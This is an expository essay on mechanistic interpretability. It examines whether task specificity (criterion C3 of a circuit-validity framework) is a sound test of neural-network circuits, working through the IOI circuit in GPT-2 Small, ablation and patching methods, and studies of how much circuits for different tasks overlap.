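# Is task specificity the right test of a mechanism when neural networks reuse components?

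## What is a circuit, and how is a claim about one tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's weights, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out, so researchers try to recover it by recording and altering the network's internal values while it runs. They often explain a behaviour by proposing a circuit, a small subgraph of the model's parts that they claim carries out that behaviour. The field has a fairly standard set of experiments for testing such claims.

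### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token position has its own vector of numbers, called the residual stream. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes an update from the vector's current value and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself but carries information between layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns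 to it.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, extracts information from each in proportion to its weight, and adds the total to the current position's stream. Different matrices determine where a head takes information from and what it copies. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and independently. The MLP block, the feed-forward part of the layer, works on one position at a time. It expands the position's vector into a larger set of neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron, and projects the result back into the stream.

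Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the model forms a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every one downstream of it. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 117 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. Some researchers build circuits from single neurons instead of whole components, or from features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to a concept.

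A unit of any kind may have more than one function. It is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report polysemanticity in both neurons and attention heads in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions in the same units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores this in very small networks.

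### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work by describing a circuit in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary".

To experiment on a behaviour, researchers need a task that represents it, with a set of prompts, right answers and a score. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small's average logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

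The task can be solved by detecting the repeated name, suppressing it, and copying the other name. Wang and colleagues matched each of these steps to a group of heads. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", where they attend to the first "John" and add its position to the stream. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to", where they attend to the second "John" and pass on a signal that steers later heads away from that name. Name mover heads also act at "to", where they attend to the names in the sentence and copy the one they attend to, which is "Mary" because "John" has been suppressed.

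They found these heads by working backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that directly affected the two names' scores, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They also checked the proposed roles separately. When they fed a name straight through a name mover's copying matrices, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

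The full circuit is more complicated than these three steps, with 26 heads in seven classes. Induction heads, helped by previous token heads, detect the repetition in a second way. Two negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Eight backup name movers normally contribute little but take over when an experimenter disables the regular ones. The account covers only attention heads. The MLP blocks stayed switched on throughout, and the model could not do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer were removed.

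Researchers still use the circuit as a test case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adopts the circuit's published assignment of heads to roles, with one refinement from later work, which identified one of the negative name movers as a copy-suppression head. Such a head lowers the score of a token that other heads would otherwise copy.

### Ablation and patching

The basic experiment is ablation, in which the experimenter removes a unit's contribution and measures how the score changes. Later components still need input, so the experimenter has to replace the missing output with something else.

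Zero ablation replaces a unit's output with zeros. It is easy, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the unit's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it and instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the unit's average output over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes only what varies across the set. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Resample ablation substitutes the unit's output on one other real prompt, so the new value is one the unit does produce on some input. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, changed the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely.

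Activation patching is the general technique of copying an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) set out the steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to" after the same opening clause. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other, overwriting one activation with the saved value. The researcher records how far the logits for "Mary" and "John" move, then repeats the process for the next component.

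The direction of copying determines what the test shows. Noising copies a unit's activation from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and a drop in the score means the unit was necessary. Denoising copies the activation from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, and the unit was sufficient if the score recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If two components must both supply correct information, like the inputs of an AND gate, denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either one is enough, as in an OR gate, noising one alone doesn't lower the score. Name movers and their backups behave roughly like an OR gate, so noising the name movers understates their contribution.

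Patching only picks up components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the roles of Mary and John reveals where the model tracks the indirect object, but it would not reveal a component that registers only that the sentence contains names. The results also don't extend beyond the prompts used. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. On these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the prompts used in the analysis.

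Patching every edge separately is slow, even in GPT-2 Small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, it takes the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs and multiplies it by the slope of the loss with respect to v's input:

score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one, and L is the negative of the task score. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every edge. But the slope at one point can be near zero even where a full swap would change the output a lot. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, therefore averages the slope over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs; five were enough. On most of their six tasks, EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP. IOI was an exception, and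 with the logit difference as the score, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off there at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%.

### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, the usual headline number is its faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues define it as

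faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score, b the whole model's score on clean prompts, and b′ its score on corrupted prompts. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 3.5 on clean prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone reaches 2.9. Its faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that has IOI among its four tasks, use the same ratio with the fully ablated model as the zero point. Wang and colleagues worked with the plain gap between model and circuit. It came to 0.46 out of 3.56, so the 26 heads kept 87% of the performance. How far such figures depend on the choice of ablation is a separate problem.

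Faithfulness measures sufficiency, or whether the circuit is enough on its own. Testing necessity requires the reverse experiment, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores necessity as one minus the ratio of the ablated model's performance to the intact model's. This score can be misleading for part of a circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the heads that normally write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%, a necessity score of 0.05, because the backup heads compensated.

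Redundancy is also why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one, each is perfectly faithful on its own but omits the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which the circuit and the full model should still score similarly after the same heads are removed from both. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest form of the test.

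A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. To test this, Wang and colleagues checked whether, for each head, they could find a set of other heads to remove so that removing the head as well made a difference. Every head passed, though the effect was sometimes as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

Circuits found in trained models rarely meet all of these requirements well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the requirements into statistical tests, some of which compare a circuit with random circuits from the same model. Two circuits that programmers had hard-coded into a model met the criteria, as they should. Four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, including IOI, met them only to varying degrees, though all four were far from random subnetworks. Barez and colleagues estimate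 that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Testing the description as well as the parts

A high faithfulness score means that a set of heads is enough to do the task, but not that the heads do it in the way the researchers describe. To test that, researchers use interchange interventions. They write the hypothesis as a small causal model, with variables such as "the position of the repeated name", and match each variable to some units in the network. They then copy those units' values from a donor prompt into a run on a base prompt and compare the output with the hypothesis's prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the proportion of such swaps on which the network's output matches the prediction. If donor and base are always the same prompt, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, so only swaps between different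 prompts add information. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA itself as a measure of faithfulness, applied to a hypothesis instead of a subgraph.

For example, the base could be the prompt in which John gives the drink, and the donor the one in which Mary gives it. If the S-inhibition heads carry the information about which name to avoid, copying their outputs from donor to base should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". If that happens for 90 pairs out of 100, IIA is 0.9. Wang and colleagues ran a similar early experiment on the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in outputs from sentences that altered the position signal reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than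 8% of that effect. This suggests that the duplicate token and induction heads mostly pass on where the repeated name stood, and very little about which name it was.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used swaps of this kind to look for the smallest set of heads that carries the IOI answer. They took the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 Small and tried all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They then compared ten training runs of another language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run a single head was enough to carry the answer, while another run with about the same accuracy needed five. A circuit therefore describes one trained network, and a different network can do the same task with different parts.

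### What the tests leave open

All of these experiments score the circuit on prompts for its own task, so they don't measure whether it serves that task alone. The IOI heads would get the same faithfulness, necessity and IIA scores whether they only identified indirect objects or the model also used them for a hundred other things. Wang and colleagues found that the duplicate token heads also attended to repeated tokens in random, meaningless sequences, which hints at wider use. The extreme case is a general bottleneck, a unit on which nearly every task depends. *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of Mechanistic Validity's online framework for judging claims about mechanisms, observes that such a unit is necessary for everything that passes through it but implements none of it in particular. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* adds that an effect on the target behaviour is necessary evidence but not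 sufficient. Barez and colleagues accordingly score specificity separately from necessity and sufficiency. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit, the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field, marks task specificity as the weakest of the criteria in its group.

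## What does the task-specificity criterion require?

The Mechanistic Validity framework, whose formal specifications date from May 2026, applies to claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". It sorts existing experiments under five kinds of validity and adds no new ones. It gives no overall score, because a circuit can have strong evidence of one kind and none of another. One of the five kinds, construct validity, concerns whether what a researcher has named, such as "the IOI circuit", is a coherent thing. Task specificity is the third criterion for construct validity, so its code is C3.

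Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C3 — Task Specificity* requires a researcher to score a circuit on its own task and on at least one control task, using the same method and strength of intervention. The score can be IIA or faithfulness, and the circuit passes if it does much worse on the control task. Cross-task faithfulness is a circuit's faithfulness on a task other than its own.

### What the criterion guards against

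The logits at the final position depend only on the residual stream there after the last layer, so copying that residual stream from one prompt into another always makes the model give the donor prompt's answer. The hypothesis "this unit holds the answer" therefore gets a near-perfect IIA on any task the model does well. Ablating the unit destroys performance, and restoring it brings performance back. These results hold for IOI, arithmetic and translation alike, but they don't help explain how the model picks "Mary" over "John".

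Other cases are less obvious. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could still do IOI after they knocked out any single MLP block except the first. By the usual test, the first MLP block is necessary for IOI. But it also processes every token before the later layers do, so it is probably necessary for nearly every other task too. Mechanistic Validity compares such a general bottleneck to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line is not a step in making any particular product. Induction heads and copying heads are harder to judge because many tasks use them, and a researcher who studies only one task can easily mistake them for components specific to that task.

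The best argument for C3 is that necessity, sufficiency and IIA on a single task can all be high for a unit that explains nothing about the task, and a researcher has to look at a second task to discover this.

The control can stay within one sentence instead of using a separate task, as in one version of a sister criterion, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I3 — Specificity*. Suppose a researcher claims that certain directions in a component's activations carry the number of the subject, singular or plural. The researcher swaps the same directions to see whether they also carry the number of the object. A hub that passes on all grammatical information would carry both, so an IIA near zero for the object counts against the hub explanation. The two measurements use the same sentences and nearly the same positions, which removes many of the incidental differences between separate tasks.

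### The ratio and its pass mark

C3 compares the two scores by dividing them:

R = IIA(own task) / IIA(control task)

An R of 1 means that the circuit scores equally on both tasks, and the pass mark is 2. The criterion page uses the example of subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue a phrase such as "The author near the cars" with "is" instead of "are". The supposed mechanism is one MLP block in GPT-2 Small with an IIA of 0.48. The control task is greater-than, where the model completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. With a hypothetical score of 0.10 on greater-than, R would be 4.8 and the claim would pass. With a hypothetical score of 0.45, R would be 1.07 and the block would be a "general information-processing locus", which is a weaker and different claim. The 0.48 would mean little by itself. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* says a reader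 would also need to know the scores of random vectors and of an untrained model, the score on another task, and whether the result replicates across seeds.

The pass rule appears in two wordings. In one, a circuit passes if its ratio R is at least 2 *or* its control score is not significantly above chance. In the other, it needs a ratio of at least 2 *with* a control score not significantly above chance. The two can give different results because R depends on the chance level. Suppose the control task has two possible answers, so that guessing scores 0.50, and the circuit scores 0.95 on its own task and 0.50 on the control. The circuit is useless for the control task, which is as specific as a circuit can be, yet R is only 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. Even a perfect score on its own task would only raise R to 2. This circuit passes under "or" and fails under "with". But under "or", a circuit can also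 pass because the control experiment used so few prompts that almost no score would be significantly above chance.

A very low floor causes the opposite problem. A circuit with an IIA of 0.06 on its own task and 0.02 on the control has an R of 3 but does hardly anything on either. Subtracting chance from both scores first would fix the two-answer case, but the denominator for a specific circuit would then be close to zero, so small changes in the control score would change the ratio a lot. With 0.95 on the circuit's own task and chance at 0.50, a control score of 0.51 gives a corrected ratio of 45, and 0.52 gives 22.5. A reader is better off with the two raw scores and the chance level than with any single ratio.

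Faithfulness can also be negative. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) got faithfulness values for the IOI circuit from below 0% to above 100% by changing the details of the ablation. A circuit that scored −0.2 on its own task and −0.1 on the control would have an R of exactly 2 and would pass, even though it ranks the wrong answer higher on both.

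Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* gives a second formula for the same criterion, using faithfulness F:

S = (F(own task) − F(control task)) / F(own task)

Dividing each term by F(own task) gives S = 1 − F(control task) / F(own task). If R uses the same score, then S = 1 − 1/R, so S adds no information to R, though it is easier to read. S is 1 when the circuit scores 0 on the control task, 0 when it scores equally on both tasks, and negative when it scores higher on the control task than on its own. The specification calls specificity strong when S is above 0.5, which corresponds to an R above 2. The hypothetical ratios of 4.8 and 1.07 correspond to S values of 0.79 and 0.06.

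The two formulas, however, have different pass marks. Under the second, S only has to be positive, which means an R above 1. A circuit that scores 0.48 on its own task and 0.30 on the control has an R of 1.6 and an S of 0.375, so it fails under the first formula and passes under the second. Criterion I3 in Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* and criterion E3 in Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity* are two further versions of the ratio, applied to the damage that an intervention does.

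| Criterion | Quantity compared across tasks | Pass mark | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, criterion page | IIA or faithfulness | R of at least 2 | Unrelated |
| C3, formal specification | Faithfulness | S above 0 (R above 1) | Related |
| I3, specificity | Share of performance lost when the circuit is ablated | Ratio above 1 | Related |
| E3, selectivity | Effect of an intervention at matched strength | Ratio above 3 | Related |

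According to the formal specification, no published circuit paper reports a selectivity ratio, though researchers have scored one task's circuit on another task. The specification's thresholds are therefore not based on published ratios and are best read as rules of thumb.

The choice of quantity matters more than the exact threshold. Faithfulness measures what a circuit does when run alone, while I3 measures what happens when the circuit is removed. The first MLP block of GPT-2 Small cannot do any task with everything else ablated, so its faithfulness would be low on every task. A researcher could detect that it is a general bottleneck only by ablating it and seeing performance drop on every task.

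### Where the idea comes from

C3 adapts discriminant validity, a concept from psychological testing. Psychologists measure traits that nobody can observe directly, and Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959 that a good measure must meet two conditions. A questionnaire about anxiety should agree with other measures of anxiety, such as a clinician's rating (convergent validity), and agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). If it correlated just as strongly with a questionnaire about sociability, both might be picking up something else, such as a habit of ticking "yes". To check this systematically, researchers measure every trait by every method and tabulate all the correlations in what Campbell and Fiske called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

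Mechanistic Validity carries this over by treating circuits as the traits and circuit-finding techniques as the methods. For circuit i and methods a and b, the condition is

r(ia, ib) > r(ia, jb) for every other circuit j

Here r(ia, ib) is the agreement between methods a and b about circuit i, and r(ia, jb) is the agreement between method a's version of circuit i and method b's version of circuit j. Suppose a researcher looks for the IOI and greater-than circuits twice, once by attribution patching and once by inspecting the weights. The patching version of the IOI circuit should have more in common with the weight-based version of IOI than with the weight-based version of greater-than.

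C3 is a much smaller version of this, with one circuit, one method and one other task. It also replaces a relative standard with an absolute one. Campbell and Fiske's inequality lets two traits correlate, even strongly, as long as the measures of each trait correlate more strongly with one another. By that standard, two circuits could share many heads and still be distinct, but a fixed ratio of 2 makes no allowance for that overlap.

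Double dissociation comes from neuropsychology, where Shallice set out its logic in 1988. Suppose a patient with damage to brain region A reads badly but recognises faces normally. Region A may be specific to reading, or reading may be the more demanding task, so that any loss of general capacity shows up there first. Now suppose a second patient, with damage to region B, recognises faces badly but reads normally. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both patients, because reading would have to be the harder task for one and the easier task for the other. The equivalent for circuits is that ablating the IOI circuit impairs IOI and spares greater-than, while ablating the greater-than circuit does the reverse.

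C3 requires only half of this, because it scores a single circuit on two tasks. A high R could mean that the circuit is specific, or that any partial network does badly on the control task. Researchers disagree about whether even the full crossed pattern proves that two mechanisms are separate.

The term "control task" comes from research on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, off a model's activations. High accuracy suggests that the activations encode the property, but a powerful enough probe could have memorised the answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving every word type a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are unrelated to language, a probe should be able to learn them only by memorising. Hewitt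 and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on this control task, and found that popular probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, were not selective. Selectivity also affected conclusions about where ELMo stores grammar, because first-layer probes were slightly more accurate for parts of speech than second-layer probes but substantially less selective. Barez and colleagues still give the same subtraction in their 2026 survey.

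Hewitt and Liang's control task is only loosely parallel to C3. It tests the probe, and its labels are random by design, so it has no real mechanism to share with the original task. In contrast, the model has learned both greater-than and subject-verb agreement, and a circuit may score well on both because the model actually uses it for both.

Even random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks lack the ambiguity of real language and reward pure memorisation, because a word such as "love" always gets the same label even though it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depended on the model's representations as well as the probe. If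 a control score is hard to interpret when the labels are random, it will be harder to interpret when the control is a task the model has learned.

### The dissociation matrix

Double dissociation extends to any number of circuits. The researcher lists the circuits down the side of a grid and the tasks across the top, ablates each circuit in turn, and records how far each task's score falls. Mechanistic Validity calls this a dissociation matrix. Here is one with invented numbers, as shares of performance lost:

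| Ablated | IOI | Greater-than | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Greater-than circuit | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Agreement circuit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| First MLP block | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If every circuit serves only its own task, the large numbers fall on the diagonal. The IOI and greater-than circuits in this grid doubly dissociate. Removing either the IOI or the agreement circuit does some damage to the other's task, so the two may share parts. The last row is high throughout, as one would expect of a general bottleneck. If a column is high throughout, its task probably depends on many parts of the network or is just fragile.

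A single R compares only two cells in a row, and the rest of the matrix helps interpret them. Losing the greater-than circuit barely affects the agreement task, so general fragility is a poor explanation for the 0.4 in the top row. The matrix still does not distinguish a bottleneck from a subroutine that is useful for many tasks. Mechanistic Validity describes a uniformly high row as a general bottleneck in one place and as a shared resource in another.

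The framework's audit of the IOI circuit contains a matrix of this kind, with three circuits and four tasks, and eleven of its twelve cells hold question marks. The audit marks both C3 and I3 as "not tested", which is fair, because Wang and colleagues did not run their circuit on a related task such as subject-verb agreement or check what its removal does to other abilities. Their closest check used sequences of random tokens. On these, the circuit's two main previous token heads had the highest scores in the model for attending to the previous token, and two of its induction heads were among the top five for induction. So some of the circuit's parts work outside IOI, but the check didn't measure how the whole circuit would do on another task.

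Other statements in the audit do not match the papers they rely on. The one filled cell gives an 87% drop in performance when the IOI circuit is ablated, and the *Internal Validity* specification likewise reports that ablating the name movers cuts the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.46. In Wang and colleagues' paper, both figures come from the reverse experiment, in which the circuit runs alone. It keeps 87% of the full model's performance, and its logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's. Removing the name movers lowered performance so little, because their backups compensated, that they would count as "not necessary" under the specification's own cut-off of a 10% loss.

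The paper's baseline circuit is a smaller, hand-picked version of the IOI circuit without the backup and negative heads. The audit also mistakenly describes the baseline as a set of randomly chosen components of equal size.

The audit argues that the IOI circuit may not be unique, citing work that supposedly found alternative IOI circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did find many circuits for one behaviour, but in networks small enough for them to list every candidate. One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, contained 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. This result makes it plausible that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small is not unique, but does not demonstrate it.

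A sample verdict in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* gives the name movers a specificity of 14.2 against subject-verb agreement. The audit lists that comparison as untested, so the number is presumably there to show the format.

### Specificity in another sense

Some researchers use "specificity" for a different test, in which a circuit must outperform a random one of the same size. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 Small by removing edges, then compared each circuit with a random subgraph that had the same number of edges. The random subgraph scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours held out from training. This shows that the choice of edges matters, since keeping several hundred arbitrary ones is not enough.

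Beating a random subgraph does not show that the edges serve only one task. If the same few hundred edges were faithful for all seven behaviours, they would beat the random subgraph on each one and still fail C3. Mechanistic Validity mixes these two senses of specificity by naming the random baseline as the most common control for it, on the same page that explains why specificity needs a second task.

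### Related tasks, unrelated tasks and transfer

A researcher who wants to apply C3 still has to choose a control task, and the framework gives conflicting instructions for choosing it. The criterion page requires an unrelated task with a different computational structure, and suggests greater-than or gendered pronouns as controls for IOI. (In the pronoun task, the model continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".) The formal specification requires a *related* task and rules out easy contrasts. It gives subject-verb agreement as an informative control for IOI and modular arithmetic as a trivial one. It also lists IOI as the related task for gendered pronouns, although the criterion page uses the same pair as an example of unrelated tasks.

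Almost any language circuit will score badly on modular arithmetic, so a low score there proves little. IOI and subject-verb agreement both require the model to keep track of grammatical roles across a sentence, so a circuit that does only one of them has passed a much harder test. But related tasks are also the most likely to share a subroutine, so a high score on a related control task counts less against the circuit than a high score on an unrelated one.

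Mechanistic Validity's *D06 — Cross-Task Transfer* treats a high score as a discovery. It defines the transfer from task A to task B as

T(A→B) = (score of A's circuit on task B) / (score of B's own circuit on task B)

A T of 1 means that the circuit found for A does B's task as well as B's own circuit does. Transfer above 80% indicates a strong shared mechanism, 40–80% indicates shared parts in different combinations, and below 20% indicates distinct circuits. Transfer can differ by direction. If A's circuit contains all of B's plus other parts, it will do B's task, but B's circuit will fail at A's.

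Suppose the IOI circuit scores 0.8 on IOI and 0.7 on another task, whose own circuit scores 0.8. Then R is 1.14 and the IOI circuit fails C3. But T is 0.88, so the same experiment shows a strong shared mechanism. T is also less sensitive to task difficulty, because it compares two circuits on the same task. If the other task is hard for any partial network, both scores in T fall, but only the denominator of R does.

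The framework also exempts some general mechanisms from C3. In its case study of induction heads, the entry for C3 reads "N/A (honest scope)", because their discoverers described them from the start as a general mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. Successor heads, which map Monday to Tuesday, January to February and 1 to 2, get the same exemption. Copy suppression isn't specific to one task either, but it gets a "partial". The summary for induction heads nevertheless counts them as passing all five construct criteria, including C3. The result can therefore depend on how a mechanism is labelled. A head that copies names fails C3 if its discoverer presents it as part of an IOI mechanism and it turns out to work elsewhere too, but it would be exempt if it were called a "copying head".

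## How much do circuits for different tasks overlap?

C3 would be easy to meet if each task used its own parts of the network. Several research groups have tested whether this is so by finding circuits for many tasks in the same model and comparing them. Some conclude that circuits for unrelated tasks are almost interchangeable, while others conclude that different abilities rely on largely separate parts of the model. They disagree mostly because they count different units, keep different amounts of the model in each circuit and compare different tasks.

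### How much overlap chance produces

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that belong to either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. If two circuits have n units each and share a fraction s of them, then sn units belong to both and 2n − sn belong to at least one, so

J = s / (2 − s)

This comes out lower than one might expect. Two circuits with half their units in common have a J of only 0.33.

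Random circuits overlap too. If each circuit keeps a random fraction p of the model's units, about a fraction p of the first circuit's units will also be in the second. Then s = p, and the expected overlap is roughly

J(chance) = p / (2 − p)

Two circuits that each keep 10% of the units overlap by about 0.053 by chance, and two that each keep 1% overlap by 0.005. An overlap of 0.14 would therefore be about what chance would produce for circuits that each keep a quarter of the units, but about 28 times the chance level for circuits that each keep 1%.

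### Components and neurons on six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters each. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", choosing the letter that matches the colour of an object in a short passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

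They scored every unit on each of 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% for each prompt. A task's circuit consists of the units that were in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP works like attribution patching but computes the slope with modified rules that treat some quantities, such as attention weights, as constants.

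Their first measure, reuse, is the average share of a single prompt's top units that belong to the task's circuit. If the top units were random for each prompt, almost no unit would make the top 10% on half of the prompts, and reuse would be close to zero. When reuse is high, the circuit accurately describes what the model uses on a typical prompt.

Their second measure is the specificity gap:

gap(A) = (accuracy lost on A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit)

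Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 percentage points, and ablating one of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average. The gap is 40 points. It compares the effects of ablating different circuits on one task, which are the cells in one column of a dissociation matrix. C3 instead compares the effects of ablating one circuit on two tasks. Fragility alone can't produce a large gap, because every ablation would harm a fragile task. But we can't tell from the gap for addition whether ablating the addition circuit harms other tasks even more than it harms addition.

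The table gives medians for reuse and averages for the rest. Necessity here is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed than when a random set of units of the same size is removed, as a share of the model's original accuracy.

| Units | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Gap in points, zero ablation | Gap in points, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
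| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The same components recur from prompt to prompt, but with EAP-IG, removing another task's components does almost exactly as much harm as removing the task's own. With neurons, by contrast, removing the task's own does much more harm than removing another task's, but those neurons make up only about 4% of what the model uses on any one prompt. If a neuron must appear on 85% of the prompts, rather than half, to count as reused, reuse falls to nearly zero.

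High reuse alone does not show that a model has a well-developed mechanism for the task. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public checkpoints, through its training. During the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks, components that appeared on at least 95% of prompts made up 44–67% of a prompt's circuit, and reuse then declined.

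### What the component circuits have in common

The EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, more than ten times the chance level for circuits of this size. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.56 means they share 72% of their components. Two random circuits would overlap this much only if each included 72% of the model.

Uniformly random circuits are a lenient comparison, though, because EAP-IG selects MLP blocks much more often than heads. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and its circuits contain about 23 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Two random selections of 23 blocks out of 26 would share about 20 blocks, an overlap of 0.79. The circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report imply an overlap of about 0.8 in the two Gemma models. The overlap there therefore shows little beyond the fact that each circuit contains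 nearly every MLP block.

In the other models, circuits overlap more than a shared preference for MLP blocks would explain. In Llama-3.2-3B, a typical circuit has about 20 of the 28 MLP blocks and 38 of the 672 heads. Random circuits with this mix would overlap by about 0.17, but the reported sizes imply an overlap of about 0.35. All six of this model's circuits share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads). If each circuit had the same number of MLP blocks but they were chosen at random, only about three blocks would be in all six circuits.

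Li and Subramani looked at where the three heads attend from the final position. One sends 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, a common pattern in which the attention has little effect. Another attends mostly to the body of the prompt, and much of that attention goes to what the task is about (34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI). The third divides its attention between the beginning-of-text token and the prompt, and favours the answer letters in the multiple-choice tasks. These observations come from 16 prompts per task and describe only attention, so they don't establish that a head does the same job in each task. Nobody has examined the 14 MLP blocks.

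The large share of MLP blocks also explains much of the near-zero specificity gap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and the circuits for the other tasks contain roughly 16 to 21. A model with most of its MLP blocks set to zero can hardly do anything, so ablating any of these circuits is likely to ruin any task, and the gap will be small whether or not the tasks use different heads.

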